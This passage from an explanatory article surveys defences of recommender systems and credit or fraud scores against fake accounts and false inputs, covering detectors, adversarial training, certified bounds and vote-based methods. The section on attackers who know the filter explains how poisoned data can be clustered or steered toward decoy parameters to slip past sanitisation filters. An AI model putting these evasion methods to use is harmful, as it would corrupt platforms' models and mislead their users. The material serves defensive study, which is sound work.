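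share of flags that are right = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

which is 49% here. If only 0.1% of accounts were fake, it would be 9%. Even SemanticShield's false alarm rate on the clothing data, 0.51%, would mean about 50,000 genuine customers on this platform.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 90,250 of the flagged fakes and only 990 of the flagged genuine users. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a person with odd tastes may look odd to both detectors. Evidence of a different kind, such as a shared payment card, is therefore more useful than checking the same ratings again.

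Deleting every account the detector flags would remove the influence of 99,000 real customers, along with the histories behind their own recommendations. If the platform instead cuts flagged accounts to a tenth of their normal weight, those customers keep their histories and some influence. However, the caught fakes keep as much influence as 9,500 full-weight accounts, on top of the 5,000 fakes the detector missed. Down-weighting therefore removes about 85% of the attack but leaves almost three times as much of it in place as deletion does. That tradeoff seems reasonable when half the flags are wrong, but deletion seems better once a second check has confirmed the fakes.

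Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-GRS*, tried both approaches. They had noticed that recommendation models learn fake accounts faster than genuine ones, perhaps because the fakes resemble each other. After five passes through the data, they deleted the accounts that the model fitted best and restarted training. The target items still reached people's lists, and accuracy fell as they deleted more, by as much as 41%. When they deleted 5% of the data, about 18% of the deleted data was genuine.

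Their alternative identifies the items an attack is promoting from only the 0.5% of users the model fits best, almost all of whom are fake. It then gives less weight to those items and to every account linked to them. In tests on three datasets against 12 attacks, this cut the promoted items' exposure to zero, but the strictest threshold reduced accuracy by up to 31% under one attack.

The zeros should also be read with care, because no user's recommendation list contained the target items before the attack, and a defence that permanently suppressed those items would score just as well. A seller might exploit such a defence by having crude fake accounts praise a rival's new product, so that the platform suppresses it.

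### Ignoring ratings that fit badly

Some fakes will survive any screening, so the training method has to tolerate them. One old idea is a trimmed loss. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (Xu, Wu and Lian, 2023) describes a version that Cheng and Hurley proposed in 2010, in which matrix factorisation ignores the fixed percentage of ratings that it fits worst.

In the earlier example, ten genuine users, all with *p* = 1, gave a film 2 stars. One fake five-star rating raises the prediction for users like them to 2.27. If training ignores the single worst-fitting rating, it drops the fake and the prediction stays at 2. With three fakes, dropping one lowers the prediction only from 2.7 to 2.5. With ten fakes, both groups fit equally badly, and training is as likely to drop genuine ratings as fake ones.

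Trimming depends on the model fitting fake ratings poorly, but in Mu and colleagues' experiments across nine attacks, the training error fell faster on fake data than on genuine data. Trimming the ratings with the largest errors early in training would therefore mostly remove ratings from real users.

Xu and colleagues also found that the model often represents fake users' tastes as similar to those of genuine users, so an outlier filter would miss them. Their defence briefly retrains the model on a user's nearest neighbours just before making recommendations, then restores the old parameters. They expect fakes to be even rarer among those neighbours than in the whole dataset. That is doubtful if the attacker copies real users' ratings, because the accounts that copied Ana's ratings would be her nearest neighbours.

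### Adversarial training

Poisoning works by shifting the model's parameters, so a defender can train a model that still performs well after a shift. At each step, training looks for the small change *Δ* to the parameters *θ* that does the most harm, and then minimises

error(*θ*) + *λ* × error(*θ* + *Δ*)

where *λ* sets how much the worst case counts and a limit *ε* caps the size of *Δ*. (Adversarial training of credit scores usually alters the applicant's data instead.)

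Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, argue that the limit should differ between users, because those to whom the model has assigned larger numbers can tolerate a larger change. Their method, PamaCF, gives these users a higher limit. The table shows the share of users who had a target item in their top 50, averaged over target items, on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins.

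| Training method | Random profiles | Popular-item profiles | DP (optimised) | Rev (optimised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.148% | 0.120% | 0.201% | 0.246% |
| Older adversarial training | 0.201% | 0.184% | 0.034% | 0.261% |
| PamaCF | 0.070% | 0.064% | 0.021% | 0.079% |

The older method did worse than no defence against three of the four attacks, although the differences are within the variation between runs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *LoRec*, plausibly explain that adversarial training prepares a model for changes that damage its overall accuracy, whereas an attacker who promotes one item barely affects accuracy. Li and colleagues' film data fit this explanation, because the attacks lowered the model's hit ratio for films that people had watched only from 34.65% to 34.34%.

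PamaCF also improved recommendations when there was no attack, raising the share of users' held-out check-ins that appeared in their top 20 from 11.35% to 13.48%. A platform might adopt it for that reason alone. The proof behind it covers a simplified recommender with a single item, so the evidence for real systems comes from the experiments.

### Lowering suspects' weight step by step

LoRec is a training method for recommenders that predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. It combines detection with down-weighting and repeats both throughout training.

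A second model, the calibrator, estimates the probability that each user is fake. It learns from known fake accounts, labelled 1, and all the platform's actual users, labelled 0. Some of the 0 labels are wrong because some actual users are fake and nobody knows which, so training penalises the calibrator for extreme predictions. LoRec also gives each user's history to a Llama 2 language model and asks how likely the user is to be a fraudster. It then trains the calibrator's summary of each user to agree with the language model's internal representation, and doesn't use the written answer. This is meant to give the calibrator general knowledge about suspicious behaviour that the known fakes don't cover.

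LoRec then flags everyone whose estimated probability is above the average for all users. That is a crude threshold, and it catches plenty of genuine people. The weights make up for this. Every user starts with the same score *s*₀, and a user whose score is now *s* gets the weight

*σ*(*s*) ÷ *σ*(*s*₀), where *σ*(*s*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*))

In each round, flagged users lose one point, and the others share out the points that the flagged users lost.

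Suppose 1,000 users each start with 2 points, and LoRec flags 100 of them per round. Each of the other 900 gains 0.11 points. One flag reduces a user's weight to 0.83, and five in a row reduce it to 0.05. If LoRec flags a user once and then clears them nine times, they return to full weight.

If LoRec flags a share *f* of all users, and flags one user with probability *π*, that user's score changes on average by (*f* − *π*) ÷ (1 − *f*) per round. Users it flags more often than average therefore gradually lose influence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues prove that fake users as a group lose points and genuine users as a group gain them, under assumptions about how the estimated probabilities are distributed. A genuine user with unusual tastes can still lose influence if LoRec keeps flagging them.

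In tests of LoRec, fake accounts made up 1% of users. On ratings from Amazon's arts category, fake accounts with random profiles got the average target item into the top 50 recommendations for 5.65% of users, or roughly 4,000 people. LoRec cut this to 0.58%, or about 400. Against the optimised DP attack, it cut the share from 1.98% to 0.44%. Accuracy on a news dataset hardly changed.

In the same experiments, a defence trained on one kind of attack failed against another. GraphRfi, an earlier detector, was trained on fake profiles padded with popular items. On the news data, it reduced the exposure from such profiles from 0.259% to 0.206%. Under the DP attack, however, exposure was 0.123% with GraphRfi and 0.099% with no defence, a gap well outside the variation between runs. LoRec was trained on the same fake profiles and reduced exposure under the DP attack to 0.004%. This is good evidence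 that LoRec can handle unfamiliar attacks. But the DP attack was published years before LoRec, so the result does not show how well LoRec resists attacks designed to evade it.

### Attackers who know the filter

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Koh and colleagues built three such attacks against data sanitisation, which removes anomalous examples before training. They attacked classifiers, including a spam filter and a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, so the results apply to recommenders only by analogy.

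The defender could use any of five filters, and each removed the most anomalous 5% of every class.

| What the filter removes | How the attack gets past it |
|---|---|
| Points far from the average of their class | It searches only within the permitted distance |
| Points far from that average, measured along the line between the two classes | It searches only within the permitted distance |
| Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | It places poisoned points next to each other |
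| Points that the trained model fits badly | It steers training towards a model that fits them well |
| Points that don't follow the main patterns in the data | It groups the points until they form a pattern |

The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 emails on top of 4,137 for the spam filter. Against whichever screening method worked best, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for the spam filter and from 12% to 29% for the film reviews. Each screening method removed more examples than the attacker had added, but most of the poisoned examples remained.

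Attackers can evade some filters by placing poisoned examples close together. A filter that measures each email's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour may catch one strange email but miss six nearly identical ones, because each has five close neighbours. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the kinds of classifier they studied and a fixed filter of a common type, an attacker can group the poison into two distinct points without weakening the attack. Adding a little random noise to the copies also lets the attacker evade a check for exact duplicates.

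To get past the filter that removes badly fitted points, the attacker first picks a decoy, a set of model parameters that makes many mistakes on new data but fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poisoned points that would lead training to the decoy. Once training reaches it, the model fits the poisoned points well, so the filter removes few of them. One version of this attack took 27 seconds to find poisoned points that raised the spam filter's error to 17%.

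None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so anyone who had tested only against those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked. But an attacker who knows what a filter accepts can search for the acceptable data that does the most damage.

The attackers in these experiments had unusual advantages because they knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The filter for badly fitted points worked much better when the defender switched to a different training algorithm or error measure. Some datasets were also hard to attack, such as one used to train a model to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The attack hardly affected that model, consistent with earlier work that proved a limit on the damage there. Such limits, called certified guarantees, do not depend on guessing the attacker's method.

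### What later defences changed

Later defences use evidence that is harder to fake. SemanticShield and LoRec take into account what the items are, so a user's history has to make sense to a reader as well as pass statistical tests. Trust-GRS looks at how quickly the model learns an account. *GuardAgent* (2026) keeps updating its decision rules as attacks on item text change. Running a language model over a whole dataset is expensive, and *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use one only for doubtful cases or to write filtering rules.

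Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generate fake users that promote items more strongly than earlier attacks did and are harder to detect. Small campaigns are hard to detect whatever the method. Mao and colleagues ran a simple detector that looks for items appearing together suspiciously often. In every setting they tried, it did worse when fake accounts made up 0.05% of users than when they made up 0.1%.

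A filter can also fail because it checks the wrong data. The attack in *VENOMREC* (2026) promotes its targets by altering the content of items, so a filter that examined user histories had almost no effect. The targets' exposure score was 0.7174 with the filter and 0.7170 without it.

Almost all of this evidence comes from public datasets to which researchers added the fake accounts themselves, so nobody knows the true detection rate on a live platform. *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences rarely deal with unlabelled real data.

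### Signs that a filter is being evaded

A fall in the number of flags may mean that attackers have given up or that they have learnt the rules. Staff can often tell which by looking at accounts just below the thresholds. If the filter flags accounts whose similarity to another account exceeds 0.9, and an unusual number score between 0.88 and 0.9, somebody has probably found the limit. Other warning signs are tight groups of new accounts that each look normal, and accounts that pause whenever the platform discards their ratings and later resume. Nguyen and colleagues' agents behave this way, so they recommend defences that can handle a whole campaign.

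Poisoning can also show up in how an item performs. A product may climb the rankings mainly on ratings from accounts with little else in common, while later buyers return it or give it one star. This evidence comes late, but it is hard to fake because it depends on real customers.

The direct way to measure misses is to investigate accounts that the filter has passed. Random checks are inefficient because missed fakes are rare. In the example with 10 million accounts, 5,000 of the 9.8 million unflagged accounts are fake, so staff would have to investigate about 2,000 to find one fake. They will find more by starting with the accounts behind whatever has risen fastest that week, while keeping a small random sample to catch campaigns that rise slowly.

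## Capping each account's influence, with proof

A certified guarantee limits the damage that undetected fake accounts can do, whatever ratings they enter, as long as the attack stays within a stated budget. How much protection this gives depends on how the proof defines damage. A limit on the average error across a catalogue, for example, may still allow a seller to give a single product a large boost.

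### A limit that tightens as a user rates more

Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, define damage by imagining a new user who rates products one at a time. Before each rating, the model gives a probability for every rating the user might choose. Work out those probabilities twice, once from the honest users' data alone (*p*) and once with the fake accounts included (*q*). The gap between the two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

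sum over possible ratings of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

which is zero when they agree. Distortion is the average gap over the first *n* products, for users whose ratings follow the clean predictions.

If manipulators supply a share *r* of the accounts in the training data, then for any linear method of collaborative filtering

distortion ≤ (1 ÷ *n*) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *r*)).

With *r* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, the limit on distortion is 0.105 ÷ 10, or about 0.0105. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square change in the predicted rating is at most the square root of half the distortion, which is 0.073 here. Where users can only like or dislike a product, 0.073 is also the limit on the average fall in the chance of a correct prediction, so a system that is right 80% of the time without manipulation would stay right at least 72.7% of the time. After 22 ratings, the limit on the fall is just under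 5 percentage points.

Training a method on the honest data alone produces one probability distribution over complete rows of ratings, and training it on the fake data alone produces another. The method is "linear", in the sense used here, if training it on both produces the weighted average of those two distributions, with weights of 90% and 10% in this example.

The user's own ratings then shift those weights. Suppose the honest data imply an 80% chance that a user likes any given comedy, and the fake data imply 20%. The first prediction is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. The user likes the comedy, which was four times as likely under the honest data as under the fake data. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the fake data drops from 10% to 2.7%, and the next prediction is 78.4%. After the user likes a second comedy, the weight is 0.7% and the prediction is 79.6%. Fake accounts that give false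 ratings to many products soon lose their influence on this user.

Fake accounts that lie about only one product keep their influence. Suppose they copy the honest users' ratings of nine films but all like a tenth, which no honest user likes. Both sources predict the user's ratings of the first nine films equally well, so the fake data keep their 10% weight, and the predicted chance that the user likes the tenth film rises from 0 to 10%. The gap is ln(1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.105, for the tenth film and zero for the other nine, so the average is exactly the 0.0105 that the theorem allows.

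So an attacker can use the whole allowance on a target item, and Van Roy and Yan say their results give no guarantee for any single product. The same weights do imply a looser limit. For the average user in the thought experiment, a 10% share of fake accounts can't move the predicted chance of liking a product by more than 10 percentage points. At the 0.05% share that Mao and colleagues tested, the limit would be 0.05 points, which could still change the order of two products with nearly equal predictions.

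### Why nearest neighbours lack this protection

An attacker can ensure that a nearest-neighbour method always includes fake rows among the user's neighbours. In Van Roy and Yan's example, honest users all like odd-numbered products and dislike even-numbered ones, but leave various pairs of products unrated. The attacker copies each honest row and fills its gaps with wrong ratings, so half of all rows are fake.

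A new user who agrees with the honest users has rated the first ten products. To predict the user's rating of product 11, the method takes the rows that rate it and best match the user's ratings so far. Three groups of equal size tie for the best match. The first is honest rows and the second is fake copies of those rows, and both give product 11 the right rating. The third is fake copies of rows that had left product 11 blank, and these copies give it the wrong rating. The prediction is therefore 2/3 when the right answer is 1.

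Once the user rates product 11, the group with the wrong rating drops out and the method predicts product 12 correctly. But a new group of fake rows ties for first place on product 13, and the error returns. The root-mean-square distortion stays at 1 ÷ (3√2), or about 0.24, however many products the user rates. For a linear method with half its data fake, the limit on distortion falls to 0.19 after 10 ratings and 0.09 after 40.

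The example is contrived, since few attackers can see every honest row or match every honest user with a fake one. Van Roy and Yan therefore also tested the methods on Netflix film ratings, with 4,000 honest users and enough fake accounts to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. The fake accounts promoted half of the 500 films. Distortion fell for every method as users rated more films, but for users with long histories it stayed much higher for nearest neighbours than for kernel density estimation or naive Bayes. Kernel density estimation, the general form of a linear method, spreads some probability from each stored row over similar rows. Naive Bayes becomes approximately linear as the data grow. Distortion for both stayed below the theoretical limit. For users with long histories, naive Bayes was also the most accurate of the three methods and nearest neighbours the least, so the more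 robust methods were also more accurate here. None of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system.

The bound may not apply to the model a platform already runs. Matrix factorisation, for instance, isn't linear in this sense, although some related methods become linear with enough data, under certain assumptions.

### Making accounts earn their influence

The bound also depends on the share of accounts that are fake, which a platform rarely knows. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the Influence Limiter, a method for judging each account by its track record instead.

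When an account rates an item, the system records how far that rating moved its prediction for another user, Ana. If Ana later rates the item too, the system checks whether that change made the prediction better or worse. An account's credit is the total improvement it has brought, minus any harm, plus a small starting amount *c* ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of fake identities the platform wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage it will tolerate. On the next item, the system limits how far the account can move the prediction, so that a mistake can do no more damage than the account's credit.

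Each account can then do at most *c* ÷ *n* of net harm, and *n* fake accounts together can do at most *c*. Resnick and Sami call such a system (*n*, *c*)-robust. Their proof makes some mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest.

In an invented example, damage is the rise in squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, with *c* = 1 and *n* = 100. Turning one perfect prediction for Ana into a completely wrong one causes a total damage of 1. Every account starts with a credit of 0.01. The system predicts 0.5 for a new film, and a new account wants to raise that to 1. If Ana turned out to hate the film, raising the prediction by *d* would add *d* + *d*² to the squared error, so *d* can be at most 0.0099 and the account can raise the prediction only to 0.5099.

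If Ana loves the film, the error falls by 0.0098, and the account's credit almost doubles to 0.0198. After eight such successes in a row, the account has enough credit to move a prediction from 0.5 to 1.

Genuine raters have to earn their influence in the same way, and until they do, the system discards some of their information. Resnick and Sami proved that the amount it discards from each genuine rater is at most of the order of log(*n* ÷ *c*), which grows slowly with *n*. If the platform in the example wanted to withstand 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100, a new account would need 15 successes instead of eight.

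### Why unlimited fake accounts defeat any useful recommender

Resnick and Sami also proved that no other algorithm can do much better. In the worst case, any (*n*, *c*)-robust recommender must discard information of the order of log(*n* ÷ *c*) from each genuine rater, which matches the upper limit apart from a constant factor.

A fake account can build a good record by luck. An account that guesses at random whether Ana will like each film has a 1 in 256 chance of being right eight times in a row. An attacker with 256 such accounts can expect one of them to do so, and its record will look just like that of a well-informed rater. With 32,768 accounts, one will on average be right 15 times in a row. The more accounts an attacker might have, the longer the system must wait before it trusts anyone. If the number has no limit, a robust system has to ignore every genuine rater forever. A limit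 on the number of fake accounts has to come from outside the algorithm, for instance from the cost of opening them.

Even with a limited number of accounts, the guarantee applies only to one user at a time, or to one group of users who all get the same recommendations. With *c* = 1, fake accounts could in principle cause one completely wrong prediction for every customer of a shop, which might be enough for the kettle seller. The shop could set *c* to 0.01 instead, but genuine raters would then need seven extra successes, the same number as if the shop prepared for a hundred times as many fake accounts.

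The limit also applies only to net harm, so an account can rate eight popular films honestly and then use all the credit it earned to promote a bad one. Having to do Ana about as much good as harm makes the attack slow and laborious, but the bad film still gets recommended.

The Influence Limiter's most serious gap is probably that it counts only immediate damage. A fake rating can also change how the model uses later ones. Suppose fake accounts lead the model to treat two unrelated films as similar. A genuine user's rating of one film may then push Ana's prediction for the other in the wrong direction, and the system will attribute that harm to the genuine user. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more serious in recommenders than in prediction markets, because recommenders tend to use well-known algorithms and an attacker can easily work out a rating's later effects.

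### Taking a vote among many small models

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of delayed effects by analyzing the finished recommendations. Its method works with any training algorithm. It trains many models, each on only the ratings from a random sample of users, and uses each model to recommend items to the users in its sample. It then gives each user the items that the most models recommended.

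The method works because a small random sample often contains no fake accounts. In an example from Jia and colleagues' presentation, one genuine user appears in three samples. Two contain only genuine users, and the models trained on them both recommend item 1. The third contains a fake account, and its model recommends item 2, so item 1 wins the vote.

The certified intersection size, written *R* here, is the number of items from a chosen set that are sure to be among a user's recommendations when an attacker adds up to *e* fake accounts. If the set is the ten items the user would be recommended without an attack, *R* = 6 means that at least six of them will still be recommended, whatever the fake accounts do. Jia and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows all the genuine ratings and the algorithm, and whose fake accounts can rate every item.

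To find *R*, start with each item's share of the vote, meaning the fraction of all possible samples whose models recommend it to the user. The attacker can't change the votes of models that saw no fake accounts. But adding fake accounts creates new samples, and in the worst case every model trained on one of these votes as the attacker wishes. The theorem measures the new votes by

*σ* = (*s* ÷ (*n* + *e*)) × C(*n* + *e*, *s*) ÷ C(*n*, *s*) − *s* ÷ *n*

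where *n* is now the number of genuine users, *s* is the number of users in a sample, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* users from *a*. In words, *σ* is the number of possible samples that contain both this user and a fake account, divided by the number of samples without any fake accounts.

The smaller of the two main datasets, MovieLens-100k, has 943 users, and the main tests used samples of 200. For one fake account, the formula simplifies to 200 ÷ 744 − 200 ÷ 943, which is about 0.057. For five fake accounts, the full formula gives 0.48.

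To leave fewer than *R* items from the set on a list of ten, the attacker has to lift 11 − *R* outside items level with or above the set's *R*th strongest item. When each model recommends one item, the theorem certifies *R* if

share of the *R*th item > (combined share of *m* outside items + *σ*) ÷ *m*

for at least one *m* between 1 and 11 − *R*. The *m* items are the weakest of the 11 − *R* strongest outsiders. The division by *m* matters because the attacker has to spread the new votes over several items. An earlier guarantee, which Jia and colleagues adapted from classifiers for comparison, considers each item separately and gives much weaker results.

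The condition also puts an upper limit on what the method can certify. A user is included only 200 times in every 943, so the shares of all items add up to at most 0.212. The last column below assumes the most favourable split of those votes.

| Fake accounts | *σ* | Most items out of ten that the theorem could certify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 1 |
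| 11 | 2.62 | 0 |

*σ* can exceed 1 because samples with a fake account eventually outnumber those without. Eleven fake accounts equal only about 1.2% of the number of genuine users. Using smaller samples would protect against more fake accounts, because each sample is less likely to include one, but models trained on fewer users are less accurate.

### What the vote costs

The vote reduces accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. Jia and colleagues hid a quarter of each user's ratings and then recommended ten films to each user. Each cell shows precision (the share of the ten that were among the user's hidden films), followed by recall (the share of the hidden films that were recommended).

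| Dataset and training algorithm | One ordinary model | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item similarity | 33.1% / 17.6% | 33.3% / 17.8% |
| MovieLens-100k, BPR | 35.0% / 18.2% | 35.2% / 17.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, item similarity | 27.0% / 10.4% | 26.3% / 10.4% |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 32.4% / 11.8% | 36.3% / 11.9% |

These results come from samples of 300 users on the smaller dataset and 1,000 on the larger, whereas the main tests of the guarantee used 200 and 500. With samples of 300, the maximum the theorem could certify on the smaller dataset falls to seven items against one fake account and one item against five fake accounts. Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy at the other sample sizes they tried, so the mismatch probably makes little difference.

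Computing power is a bigger obstacle. The main tests trained 100,000 models per dataset. Good recommendations need far fewer, but nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the method has to estimate the shares. It needs many models to make those estimates precise enough to certify anything useful. With 100,000 models, Jia and colleagues could state *R* for all users at once with 99.9% confidence. On a dataset of 10 million ratings, they used only 1,000 models, each trained on 5,000 users.

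The calculation also assumes that the existing ratings are clean. If some already come from fake accounts, the platform would learn only how much additional fake accounts could change its current recommendations.

### The missing guarantee against promotion

Even a strong certificate may not stop the kettle seller. If it guarantees that eight of ten recommendations will survive, two places are still open, and the seller needs only one. Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work. They say the missing result is an upper limit on how many genuine users would see the target item, and no later work appears to have proved one.

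A weak version does follow from their theorem, which holds for any set of items. If the set is everything in the catalogue except the kettle, and the theorem certifies all ten places for that set, the kettle can't be on the list. This requires the tenth item's share to exceed the kettle's by more than *σ*. That is impossible when each model recommends one item, because ten items can't all have a share above 0.057 if the total is only 0.212. If each model recommends ten items, all ten can have shares of up to 0.212. The certificate is then possible against one or two fake accounts, but not against three, for which *σ* is 0.219. Samples of 50 users would extend it to at most 13 fake accounts.

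### Screening one proposal at a time

Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) presents a protocol with a guarantee that holds even if most users are malicious. The guarantee measures damage as lost benefit. In each round, someone proposes that a particular user try a particular film, restaurant or merchant, and the protocol decides whether to go ahead. The user then reports how good or bad the result was, on a scale from −*ρ* to *ρ*.

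The comparison is with an ideal in which the honest users had known from the start which items were good for them as a group, and had accepted those and no others. After *T* proposals among *N* users and items, the honest users' total benefit falls short of that ideal by at most the order of

*ρ* × (*N* × *T*²)^(1/3).

If *k* is the number of proposals per participant, the shortfall per participant grows as *k*^(2/3). This is slower than *k*, so the loss per proposal shrinks over time, but halving it takes eight times as many proposals. Christiano also proved that no protocol can get the loss below the order of *k*^(1/2) per dishonest user, because the honest users need that many bad experiences to identify them. The theorem leaves out the constant factors, so a shop can't use it to calculate how much it would lose in its first year.

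The protocol keeps a table with a probability of going ahead for every pair of participants, and all of these probabilities start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm chooses two numbers for every pair, a "cut" *C* and a "join" *J*, and updates the probability *P* to

(1 − *J* − *C*) × *P* + *J*.

For example, if *P* = 0.8, *C* = 0.2 and *J* = 0.05, the new probability is 0.65. The algorithm makes these adjustments in small steps and for groups of participants, so one user's bad experience with a merchant can protect users who have never dealt with that merchant. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so people with incompatible tastes don't have to agree on which items are good.

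The protocol needs a way to verify users' identities, and each additional fake identity increases the loss. It also assumes that honest users follow it, but doesn't give each of them an incentive to do so.

The main obstacle to using this method in most recommenders is that it filters proposals and does not rank them. It can help someone who has found a kettle decide whether to trust the merchant, but it can't pick the best of several hundred kettles. Christiano calls it a very inappropriate model for that kind of choice. Someone has to propose good items first, and if the proposals come from an ordinary recommendation model, fake accounts can influence them.

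### When users' complaints set the guarantee

Guarantees meant to protect users from unwanted content can create a new way to attack the recommender. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) introduced a recommender that limits how often people see items they would mark "Not Interested". One model ranks the items, and another estimates the risk that the user will reject each one. A filter then replaces every item whose risk is above a threshold with one that the user has already seen and not rejected.

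The platform sets the threshold with the help of *Q* calibration users, whose feedback it holds back for this purpose. It makes the filter just strict enough that

(*Q* ÷ (*Q* + 1)) × (average share of unwanted items) + 1 ÷ (*Q* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the share of unwanted items that the platform will accept. If future users resemble the calibration users, the expected share of unwanted items in their recommendations will be at most *α*.

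Some of the same researchers then examined what happens if a group of users abuses the button. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, proved that if *K* of the calibration users coordinate and reject a share *a* of their recommendations, the expected share of unwanted items for everyone else is at most

*α* − *a* × *K* ÷ (*Q* + 1)

or zero if that is negative. The attack makes the formal guarantee stronger. Suppose *α* is 2% and 40 of 4,000 calibration users reject everything they see. They use up 1 percentage point of the allowance, so the filter has to hold the other users' share of unwanted items to 1%. If *α* were 1%, the filter would have to remove almost everything with any risk at all, including many items that people would have liked.

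A small group can do this because genuine users hardly ever press the button. Users of Kuaishou, the Chinese video site that supplied the data for the experiments, reject about 0.002% of what they see. If 1% of users rejected 10% of their videos, they would produce about 50 times as many rejections as everyone else combined.

Rejecting the videos that the platform considers safest does the most damage, because the filter removes those last. With this strategy, 1% of users (about 40 people) reduced nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, by up to 20% for everyone else. The paper's formula subtracts one score from another, so the 20% is probably in percentage points. Up to 80% of the recommended videos were ones the user had already seen.

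That strategy requires the platform's internal risk scores, which outsiders normally can't see. Attackers without the scores could instead reject the videos with the most likes. When 0.2% of users rejected 10% of their videos, this approach reduced nDCG by about 2%, compared with about 10% for attackers who knew the scores. When attackers rejected less than 1% of their videos, the strategies that didn't use the scores had little effect. The 20% figure is therefore a worst case, and a small group would realistically do much less damage.

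The attackers also couldn't target particular videos. De Toni and colleagues compared a group that rejected only videos with a particular tag with a group that rejected the same number at random, and found no appreciable difference in how often other users saw videos with that tag. The threshold depends on how many items people reject, not on which ones. The attack would therefore be of little use to a rival trying to suppress one creator's videos, but it could be used to make the whole service worse. A few well-meaning users who reject a lot of videos could have the same effect by accident.

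De Toni and colleagues propose giving each user a separate threshold, calculated from that user's own feedback. Coordinated rejections then affect only the people who make them. Under the strongest attack, separate thresholds raised nDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1, by up to 0.3 compared with the shared threshold, and cut the number of repeated videos by about 99%. These results come from simulations on stored data.

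Separate thresholds work less well for new users. The term 1 ÷ (*Q* + 1) cannot exceed *α*, even if the user has never rejected anything, so a guarantee of 1% needs at least 99 observations from that user. Until then the platform needs a default, and De Toni and colleagues suggest borrowing the risk tolerance of similar or socially connected users. If members of a coordinated group could pass as similar to new users, the group would regain some influence over them.

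## Hardening credit and fraud scores against false inputs

Limiting the influence of fake accounts protects a model during training, but it doesn't help a lender whose model was trained on accurate records and now receives a false application. The lender can make falsifying an application cost more than the loan is worth, or make the score less sensitive to the false information.

### Why tables differ from images

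Research on adversarial inputs developed around images, where an attacker changes many pixels slightly and succeeds if the change fools the model and people can't see it. Loan applications and card payments are tabular data, meaning rows of named facts. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that whether a change is imperceptible is the wrong test for such data. "Imperceptible" has no clear meaning for a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, but a fraudster knows what the switch costs. A fraudster will also spend more to get a $2,000 payment past a fraud detector than a $200 one.

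Applicants can't change every entry. A borrower types in an income and a purpose for the loan, but a credit bureau supplies the record of late payments. Some entries, such as the amount, interest rate, term and monthly instalment, have to agree with each other. Others are easy to change in only one direction. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, point out that removing a digital signature from a malicious program is easier than adding one from Microsoft.

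According to *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), card fraudsters, unlike image attackers, can choose the details they control from scratch instead of modifying an existing example. But they have a limited number of cards and want to find a pattern that works as fast as possible.

### When a lie pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the problem as a game with two moves. The lender publishes its rule, and the applicant, who knows the rule, decides what to report. If *x* is the applicant's true data, the applicant chooses the report *y* that maximises

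benefit of the decision on *y* − cost of changing *x* into *y*.

An applicant who already qualifies reports the truth. Anyone else looks for the easiest way to produce a report that the lender would accept, and submits it if approval is worth more than the effort and expense. The report can still be true. For example, if a school admits children from homes with many books, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

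The invented lender from earlier refuses anyone whose chance of default exceeds 35%. The applicant with one late payment, $18,000 of debt and an income of $40,000 could get the loan by claiming to earn $46,000. Suppose the loan is worth $600 to this applicant, and a false income claim costs $50 in trouble and worry if nobody checks it, or $2,000 if the lender demands documents that the applicant would have to forge.

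| | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lie, no check | $600 | $50 | $550 |
| Lie, documents required | $600 | $2,000 | −$1,400 |

Without a check the applicant lies, and with one the applicant doesn't.

Suppose the lender keeps accepting unchecked incomes and responds to more defaults by adjusting the model. If it lowers the limit from 35% to 25%, the lying applicant can claim $66,000, which still costs $50. The stricter limit also turns away an honest applicant with the same debt, one late payment and a real income of $50,000, who has a 32% chance of default. If the lender instead retrains the model to give income less weight, the liar needs to claim a larger income, again for $50, and gives up only when no claimed income would change the decision. By then, the lender can no longer use income to tell a safe borrower from a risky one.

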